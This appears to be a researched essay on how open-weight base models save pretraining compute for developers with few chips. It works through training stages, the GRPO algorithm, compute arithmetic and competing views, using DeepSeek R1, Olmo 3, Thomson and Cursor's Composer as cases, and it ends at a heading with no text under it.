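# Open base models as a pretraining subsidy for compute-constrained developers

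## What an open base model contains and who lacks the chips to make one

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running batches of text through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Most of the computing usually goes into a long first stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The result is called a base model. Some developers publish its weights, and anyone who downloads them can continue training from where the original developer stopped. Many universities, start-ups and companies with few chips work this way. People disagree about how much computing this saves them and how close it brings them to the best models.

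### From text to a finished model

The Olmo 3 models are good examples because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, documented every stage of their development and published the data, code and intermediate weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. After pretraining, it scored 71.7 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects, but only 48.4 on the team's composite of mathematics tests.

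In the next stage, mid-training, the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more selective mix of text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the name to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual aims as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts. Developers who do the same thing to somebody else's model generally call it continued pretraining.

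Mid-training can have a large effect for the number of tokens it uses. The Olmo team ran it twice, each time on 100 billion tokens (under 2 per cent of the pretraining volume), and averaged the two sets of weights. The mathematics composite rose from 48.4 to 69.7, the coding composite from 29.8 to 39.7, and MMLU from 71.7 to 76.9. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, but lowered the mathematics composite by eight points.

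Post-training turns this text predictor into a model people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million, many with a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The team then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning) and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and is updated based on how each one scores. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, the model scored 66.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference tuning and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips raised the score to 78.1. Those extra days produced a larger gain on IFBench, a test of exact compliance with instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

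### Reinforcement learning on one arithmetic problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) credits the name to the Tülu 3 paper of November 2024. A widely used algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

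Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the checker has the correct answer, 408. The model generates a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem. The attempts differ because generation is partly random. The checker gives each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Working in the rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
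| 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 340 + 64 | 404 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 425 − 25 | 400 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantage compares each rollout with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out this form with rewards of 1 or 0. Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right rollout gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or 1.73. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the 408 rollout somewhat more probable and those of the other three somewhat less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates a new group of rollouts,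 and the cycle repeats.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore doesn't single out 17 × 4 = 58, the mistake that made the second attempt fail. It also lowers the probability of the correct step, 17 × 20 = 340. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out only over many rollouts.

If all four rollouts are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every advantage is also 0 if all four are right. A developer who plans to use GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves the problem some of the time.

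GRPO also takes less compute than the older method, proximal policy optimisation. The older method trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group average instead.

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added rounds of supervised fine-tuning before and between the rounds of reinforcement learning for the finished product, R1.

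### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The simplest form needs only the teacher's text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as teachers without using their weights, token probabilities or hidden reasoning. A developer with the teacher's weights can also have the student generate its own output and train it to match the teacher's probabilities more closely at each token. DeepSeek built its 2026 flagship this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other domains from the same base, then distilled them into one model. Lambert and Timbers count more than ten such experts and find the same approach at several other laboratories, but not every one.

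Distillation makes it unclear which models count as "built from scratch." The Olmo team did its own pretraining, but its supervised examples include reasoning that it generated with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models that other companies had post-trained and released.

### What the download contains

An "open weights" release is a file of parameters together with a description of the network that uses them. The file is large but portable. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes. Developers seldom release the training text with it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored releases on 24 indicators of what developers disclose about pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 Base and Alibaba's Qwen 3 each met five, none of them among the seven on data acquisition. K2-Horizon is a rare exception that includes 380 checkpoints across six models, 21.6 terabytes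 of training data and the code for each step.

When a base model's pretraining data isn't released, a developer who trains the model further can't check whether that data contained the test questions, and neither can anyone else outside. Ettinger and colleagues warn that leaked test questions can make reinforcement learning appear to work even when the rewards are spurious.

Which checkpoint the developer published matters just as much. A true base model has gone through pretraining and usually mid-training, but no post-training. DeepSeek offers both the base model, V4-Pro-Base, and the post-trained V4-Pro, and their scores give a rough idea of what post-training adds. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model scored 73.5 and the post-trained model scored 87.5 at its maximum reasoning effort. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for hard-to-recall facts, they scored 55.2 and 57.9,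 and the post-trained model scored 45.0 when it answered without reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek tested the base model with solved examples in the prompt, but it fits the common view that a model's factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

Other releases exist only in post-trained form. Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, from July 2026, lists a single model that always reasons before it answers, although Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had released the earlier Kimi K2 in both base and post-trained form. A developer who starts from a post-trained model gets the benefit of its supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as its pretraining. Part of the reasoning ability of a cheap model built on Qwen 3 32B therefore comes from Alibaba's post-training, so its low cost is weak evidence of what a small budget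 can achieve with a base model.

The line between base and post-trained models has also blurred because a modern "true base" has often been trained on a good deal of the material that used to come later. Ettinger's team, for example, deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training.

### Estimating the compute, and the subsidy

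The usual estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Estimation*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI models, puts training at about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about 4 more.

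"Active" matters because most large open models are now mixtures of experts: the network contains many parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports about 1 trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. So:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting the total parameter count into the formula by mistake would give an answer more than thirty times too high.

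The same number can be used to estimate chip time. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent the run would need about 2 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). As a check, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites 2.788 million H800 hours for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model. DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens imply slightly more compute than Kimi K2's, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That works out at about a third of peak speed, which is within Epoch AI's range.

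The formula covers one successful run but leaves out all the work the developer did to decide what to run. Before the full training of Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a smaller model with 9 billion active parameters, saw its internal values grow to a level that usually makes training unstable, and devised a correction. It also found that the model learned more from reworded source texts than from repeated ones. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens to get its pretraining mix. Someone who downloads the weights benefits from this work without repeating it.

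The pretraining subsidy is the compute, data work and experimentation that a developer avoids by starting from an open base. The avoided compute usually accounts for most of the cost of training the whole model. The cost of replacing the base can differ widely from the money a developer saves by using it. A university group that downloads Kimi K2 gains a model it could not have made, but it has not saved 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any ordinary sense, because it would never have used that much compute.

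### Three ways to be short of chips

Some developers can find chips on the market but cannot afford enough hours on them. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100s, including 47 days of pretraining, mid-training and long-context training. At $2 per chip-hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which is little for a leading AI company but out of reach for most university departments. Even this team ended its later reinforcement learning run for lack of compute while the scores were still rising. For a developer in this position, each GPU-hour avoided saves money that can go to more post-training.

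Other developers have money but no cluster, so they must rent. They depend on how many connected chips a cloud provider has free, and for how long. Pretraining is hard to fit into rented capacity because the chips must exchange results constantly. *Kimi K2* describes a set-up that runs on multiples of 32 machines with eight chips each, so its smallest workable block is 256 closely linked chips. Rollouts are easier to spread across whatever chips are available, since each attempt at a problem is independent of the others, and DeepSeek built the rollout service for V4 to survive interruptions. Starting from an open base lets a renter skip pretraining, the stage that most needs a large, steady block of chips.

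United States export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, however much money they have. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for China under an earlier set of limits. The restrictions affect even routine testing. Moonshot AI ran one of Kimi K3's benchmarks on H20s, another reduced chip, although the official set-up calls for H100s. A barred developer that downloads open weights gets the product of chips it could not buy. It may also be able to rent chips abroad, where the rules permit, but then it has a renter's difficulties as well as its own. DeepSeek and Moonshot both work under these controls, and both have given away true base models that developers with better access to chips can use.

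## Three views on how far an open base takes a developer with few chips

People who build and study language models hold three main views on what an open base is worth to a developer with few chips. Some believe it removes the main obstacle, since a competent team can do the remaining training on a modest budget. Others reply that keeping up still depends on chips, because developers need them for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A third group thinks later training mostly draws out what pretraining put into the model, so the base limits everyone who builds on it. These views overlap, and the company Cursor has supplied arguments for the first two.

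### The costly part is free

In 2026 Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, built a family of models called Thomson in partnership with Imperial College London. It started from two open models by Alibaba, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, both already post-trained. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, call their method continual learning: they train a finished model further while protecting the skills it already has. Their case runs roughly as follows:

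1. Pretraining from scratch is the most expensive stage of development, and the expense shuts out most institutions.
2. An institution can skip that stage, because competitive open-weight models exist in many sizes and designs.
3. More large-scale pretraining no longer produces large improvements, so an institution loses little by leaving it to others.
4. Mid-training and post-training still produce large improvements, comparable to several successive generations of models, for far less compute.
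5. A careful team can add skills this way without erasing old ones.
6. The methods are public and work on other open models, so other institutions can repeat the process.

They conclude that "a wide range of institutions" can reach frontier performance.

The claim that modest compute is enough rests mainly on the team's own experience. At most three dozen engineers and scientists, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once, went from first experiments to finished models in three months. The larger model's final training run cost under $450,000 in chip time, although the whole programme cost about $40 million. The team also avoided large-scale distillation, arguing that it needs a stronger teacher model and rarely produces a student that beats the teacher.

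A model trained hard on law may get worse at other skills. Chen and colleagues say that in today's large models this forgetting is usually slow and easy to miss. To guard against it, they replay older kinds of training material, limit how far the model can drift, and test a broad sample of abilities at every stage. They were surprised that some abilities they had not targeted also improved. Coding got slightly worse and, they admit, is clearly below the frontier. They expect that other institutions could fix much of this by choosing an open model that is better at code. That is sensible advice, but it makes the result depend partly on whoever trains the next open model.

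The least secure premise is that more pretraining brings little, which Chen and colleagues call a general consensus. But Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told a Beijing panel in January 2026 that larger pretraining was still a key factor in models for business use, and that product companies found it very hard to do. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao gives Cursor as an example of a company that could not do its own pretraining and had weaker models than OpenAI.

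Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, makes a narrower claim than Thomson Reuters. It sells to programmers, so its model has to be excellent only at programming. Its research team describes one such model in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team built it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it calls the base model, although the K2.5 in its results table could already work as a coding agent and so was not a true base. The argument for specialising has five steps:

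1. A strong general-purpose model already contains much of what a programming model needs.
2. Continued pretraining on code deepens that knowledge and makes the later reinforcement learning more effective.
3. Reinforcement learning pays off most when the training tasks closely resemble the real work.
4. A company that runs a coding product can reproduce the real work closely, because it owns the harness and knows what users ask for.
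5. A specialised model can match larger general models at its one task and cost less to run.

Cursor tested the second step on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better before the run earned higher rewards after it. Three copies of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the common belief that stronger bases make better starting points.

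Cursor trained the model in a copy of its production system, so that it practised with nearly the same tools it would use for customers. Cursor also wrote its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' working sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two common public tests, and the request is much shorter and vaguer. Cursor argues, probably rightly, that public tests miss most of what programmers do. But outsiders can't check a private test, and a company that trains towards its own idea of good programming will tend to do well on its own test.

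Specialising also changes what the developer is competing for. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), an analyst's essay, distinguishes building budget models with better profit margins from competing directly with the best models. It says the second takes billions of dollars of compute, "if you can even get the compute".

### The case for sovereign AI

Chen and colleagues argue for continual learning partly on cost, but they also present it as a route to "SovereignAI", which they define as an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern its own AI independently. A firm that holds the weights can keep private data in-house, train the model to follow its own written principles, and decide when to replace it, whereas one that rents a closed model depends on the seller's prices, release dates and values.

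Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he said that where a firm stores its data matters less than whether it can put its tacit knowledge into models it controls, and that a firm that can't do this loses value to its model suppliers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he described a platform on which every company could build its own "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps learning from the company's work. Microsoft wants to provide that platform, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

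Later in 2026 Nadella proposed a practical test of sovereignty: whether a firm can easily replace its main general model. The Stack reports that he did so days after the United States forced Anthropic to cut off global access to two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A firm with its own copy of an open model would have kept working.

Still, a model built on Alibaba's weights is hardly independent of Alibaba. Chen and colleagues reply that sovereignty is a matter of degree. They concede that they had no control over the data Alibaba used and little over the design of the network, and that they still need other companies' chips. They also expect their dependence on Alibaba to fade. A second generation of Thomson can start from the weights of the first, and after a few rounds, they argue, the origin will hardly matter. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether this will work.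 The model might improve steadily over successive rounds, or it might drift so much that the team has to go back to a fresh open model.

Sequoia, a venture capital firm, points out that open weights give control over deployment but don't guarantee access to better models later. An institution still has to choose between staying with its own line of models, which means giving up whatever newer open models offer, and adopting each new release, which renews its dependence. The sovereignty argument is therefore strongest for institutions that would accept a model somewhat behind the best in return for control over it.

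### Chips still decide

The opposing case starts from what a developer has to do after the download. Compute-policy researchers, a leading laboratory and several Chinese developers who live with a shortage of chips have each made parts of it:

1. Most of an AI laboratory's compute goes into experiments, so a developer that wants to keep improving its model still faces a large bill after it has downloaded the weights.
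2. Strong reasoning and agent skills take large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer can't get entirely by copying another model's outputs.
3. Serving users takes chips as well, and reasoning models and agents use more of them per request.
4. Developers with many chips can use the same published methods and open weights, so these do little to close the gap.
5. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, so a lead in chips grows into a lead in know-how.

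The conclusion is that a developer with few chips will fall behind, however good its starting point.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful version of this view. It examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Each approach has to help the laboratories with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because if both gain equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". Better methods often don't, because the leaders can read the same papers and hire the same researchers. Some methods also save more at larger scale, which favours the leaders. Copying hasn't removed the need for research compute either, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for final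 training runs.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. It concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute "probably can't fully make up" the difference. However, it calls its evidence limited and says that savings can be much larger for narrow skills.

An open base passes Epoch AI's test better than a published method does. A leading laboratory gains little from downloading Kimi K2.5 because it already has a stronger model. A company with no base gets the benefit of Moonshot's training run and the experiments behind it. The fourth premise is therefore weak for open bases. But the download only brings the follower up to the level of the release, and the follower must do its own experiments and training to get any further.

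Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that an advantage in compute compounds. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Finding them takes experiments, and as AI models do more of the research, the laboratories with the most chips can run the most models to do it. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

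Chinese developers describe much the same problem. At the January panel in Beijing, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude. He said American laboratories put a great deal of it into research for the next generation, while delivery commitments already took up most of Alibaba's compute. His main point was that a company with few chips and many customers has little compute left for training. He did think scarcity had one advantage, because it forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap with the United States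 might be widening, since most American models are closed and China's open releases can give a flattering picture.

Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, an American research institute, extends the argument about serving. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he accepts that the best Chinese models may equal the best American ones, but argues that the country with more chips can still run its models far more widely across the economy. The same would apply to a company that downloads an excellent model but can run only a few copies. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* goes further and treats the capacity to run models as a driver of progress, because reasoning, agents and automated research all depend on it. In a piece published by the Center for European Policy Analysis after the release of Kimi K3, Elly Rostoum, a fellow there, wrote that with Chinese and American models close to parity,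 compute was "the deciding factor".

Recent history only partly supports this argument. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend slightly more than $53 billion over three years. Yet the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Chan credits efficient designs, smuggled chips, rented foreign computing and distillation. A very large shortage of money and chips had produced a fairly short delay. The argument also mostly concerns countries, or laboratories that do their own pretraining and want to lead the world. It is a reason to doubt that a developer can lead from an open base, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a law publisher can build a good legal model for its own customers.

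Cursor's history is some of the best evidence that chips matter. When it announced in April 2026 that it would train models on SpaceX's computers, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had scaled up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5, and it reported that each step up in compute had produced a meaningfully better model. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which cited access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit. By then, Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor has also begun to pretrain models from scratch, according to kwokchain.

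### The base sets the limit

In early 2025 the leading laboratories were improving their models quickly without pretraining new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that most of the gains in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 had come from post-training. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher and co-author of the 2026 survey of training recipes, proposed in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that such gains come from extracting and amplifying useful behaviour that the base already contains. He compares this to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, keep both all season, and make the car much faster by improving the aerodynamics and other systems.

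The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Pretraining on the internet leaves a model with more ability than it shows at first.
2. It is far more efficient to draw out an ability the model already has than to teach it a new one.
3. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat supervised training on millions of worked examples, which makes sense if the model already had most of the ability.
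4. Bigger and stronger bases have more to draw out, and post-training improves them faster.

Lambert concludes that pretraining is arguably still the most important part of training, even though most of the visible gains come later. That is a claim about how laboratories improve their own models. To conclude that a developer who builds on somebody else's base will always trail, one has to add two more premises:

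5. The company that released the base can draw out its abilities at least as well as anyone else.
6. That company starts work on its next base before outsiders can download it.

These two are easier to doubt than Lambert's four. Alibaba has little reason to perfect its models for American tax law, and Moonshot did not train Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor's harness. A follower can overtake the original developer in a field the developer neglects by drawing more out of the base. But if Lambert is right, the follower still can't go much beyond what the base contains. A laboratory with a better base that cared about the same field could overtake the follower.

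Lambert's claim about where the gains come from is compatible with large gains. In one of Lambert's examples, a team raised the average test score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining untouched. Lambert therefore rejects part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use, so a small set of examples would be enough. Lambert thinks some of the intuitions behind the paper were right but its lesson was wrong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises scores across many reasoning tests, which is more than a change of style. One can therefore accept the elicitation account and still expect Thomson Reuters to get a great deal out of Qwen.

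The way reinforcement learning works gives the account some support, since GRPO has to begin with problems the model can sometimes solve. But each improvement may bring slightly harder problems within reach, and many small steps could take the model far from its base, so the algorithm alone doesn't show where the limit is.

Critics of the account hold that post-training teaches specific skills, and they can point to projects that kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14 million training examples. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early in such training. Lambert also concedes that post-training can teach new skills, but says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is really new. Pretraining data is so large that the model has probably seen something similar. The account is therefore hard to refute, since a defender can describe almost any success as a hidden ability that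 post-training brought out.

The elicitation account also covers more stages of training than its name suggests. Lambert counts everything after the bulk of pretraining as post-training, including mid-training. But Thomson Reuters gave Qwen 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, partly to add new knowledge, and a model can't have a latent memory of a document it has never seen. Elicitation describes reinforcement learning more convincingly than it describes continued pretraining on private text.

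Cursor disputes this view even for reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that training raised both the model's average score and its best-of-K score, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If training only made the model repeat solutions it could already find, the average should rise while best-of-K stays roughly flat. Rush takes the result to suggest that the model was learning new solution paths.

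The strength of this evidence depends on K, the number of attempts. Suppose the original model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts. It has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it in 16 attempts. If training makes the same solution appear once in 10 attempts, that chance rises above 80 per cent. The best-of-16 result improves greatly, even though the original model could already produce the solution.

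### Four questions that divide them

The holders of these views disagree about four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. How much does an open base save? Chen and colleagues emphasise how little their training cost next to pretraining a model from scratch. Epoch AI counts experiments as well, and a developer goes on paying for those after the download.

2. Does post-training add ability, or does it draw out what the base has? If Lambert is right, followers must wait for a better base once they have got most of what they can out of the current one. If Rush is right, a follower with realistic tasks can keep going. That would be only partly good news for developers with few chips, because whoever could afford the most reinforcement learning could then add the most ability.

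3. Is the cost of post-training and serving outgrowing small developers? Cursor's path from an open base to SpaceX's data centres suggests that it can. Tang Jie, on the other hand, said in January that aggressive reinforcement learning still paid off, "but not that much", as ChinaTalk translates it. If returns are falling, the leaders gain less from their extra chips. The size of the audience matters too, since a firm that serves only its own staff needs far fewer chips than one that serves the public.

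4. Will good bases keep coming? All three views assume that somebody will go on giving away strong models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. Epoch AI describes companies changing course in both directions, with Alibaba leaning towards closed releases and Baidu opening its models after DeepSeek-R1. Some developers may find that followers are good for business: in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. Governments are pulling both ways as well. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, note that the American and Chinese action plans for AI both call for open models, yet CEPA describes a reported White House proposal to ban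 Chinese ones. If the releases stopped, Thomson Reuters could carry on from its own weights, but every further improvement would have to come from its own chips.

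## How much compute an open base saves

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is the simplest case to calculate because DeepSeek built it on its own base and published the cost of both. That base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a true open base, so an outsider who repeated the R1 training would have avoided the whole cost of training the base.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
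| V3-Base: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on the base | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the finished model | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The figures for the base come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for R1 from the supplement to the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that appeared in the journal *Nature*. R1-Zero is the experimental model that DeepSeek made by reinforcement learning alone. The base took 2,783,000 GPU-hours and everything after it took 147,000, so the share an outsider would avoid is

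2,783,000 ÷ (2,783,000 + 147,000) ≈ 95 per cent

For a developer with few chips, the difference in time may matter more. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips in about 12 days. It pretrained V3-Base on 2,048 chips in under two months. At the same efficiency, 512 chips would have needed about seven and a half months to produce V3-Base.

### Chip time and arithmetic

The share is higher still if one counts arithmetic instead of chip time. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* worked out the cost of a token in a rollout at about 8 FLOPs per active parameter. Generating the token takes about 4, twice the usual number, because DeepSeek's attention mechanism needs unusually heavy arithmetic. The backward pass takes another 4. Epoch AI put the average rollout at 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek later disclosed enough to count the rollouts for R1-Zero, about 5.3 million, so:

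(5.3 × 10⁶) × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 0.2 per cent of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in V3's pretraining, or about 0.5 per cent if the average rollout was 10,000 tokens long. Yet R1-Zero took nearly 4 per cent as many chip-hours as the pretraining. Each chip-hour of reinforcement learning therefore did between an eighth and a twentieth of the arithmetic of a pretraining hour. A chip processes long stretches of text at once during pretraining, but the model generates a rollout one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating.

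Epoch AI's forecast shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per training step and 64 rollouts per question, figures from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that they were the forecast's biggest source of uncertainty. The real figures were 32 and 16, so it had assumed roughly a hundred times too many rollouts. But its cost estimate for R1, about $1 million, was only about three times too high, because it had also assumed that the chips would be as busy as in pretraining, which lowered the estimate and largely offset the first error.

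### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor used far more compute for its own training than DeepSeek used for R1. When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the final model's compute had come from the base, according to Digital Applied (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* product page attributes 85 per cent of the compute to the company's own training, which leaves 15 per cent for the base. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart splits this remainder equally between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, at 7.5 per cent each.

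Cursor gives percentages but no totals. One can work backwards from the size of the base, but only after counting the tokens correctly. *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the original model. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot then took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, followed by 500 billion and 200 billion tokens in a stage with longer texts. The number of active parameters stayed at 32 billion. So:

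6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (31.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K2.5's extra training roughly doubled the compute in the base, so an estimate that used only K2's tokens would be about half the right size. The doubling fits the even split in Cursor's chart. It also means that K2.5 was itself subsidized, since Moonshot got about half of its pretraining from K2.

Dividing the base's compute by its share gives the totals:

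Composer 2: (6.0 × 10²⁴) ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor added 1.8 × 10²⁵

Composer 2.5: (6.0 × 10²⁴) ÷ 0.15 = 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor added 3.4 × 10²⁵

These figures are rough. "About a quarter" is imprecise, and Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, puts the base's share of Composer 2's compute at 20 to 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, the total compute would be 3.0 × 10²⁵. The calculation also leaves out K2.5's image encoder and Moonshot's post-training, which Cursor inherited with the weights.

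A bigger difficulty is that "compute" could mean arithmetic, chip-hours or money, and the calculation above assumes arithmetic. Suppose instead that Cursor counted chip-hours and used three times as many as Moonshot. Suppose also that Moonshot's H800s ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak, the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, while Cursor's newer B300s averaged 5 per cent of theirs during reinforcement learning. A B300's peak speed is a little over twice an H800's, so the two companies would have done about the same amount of arithmetic, and the base would account for half of Composer 2's FLOPs instead of a quarter. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no total that would settle the matter.

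The totals are at least plausible. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a much larger model, to be trained from scratch with SpaceX's AI division using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model needs about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the post, the partners can use the equivalent of a million H100s, which would finish training in about 15 days at 30 per cent of peak speed. An open base the size of K2.5 would supply only 1.5 per cent of the compute, so Cursor would save very little by accepting the design and size of another company's model.

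### Smaller budgets: Tenet and Thomson

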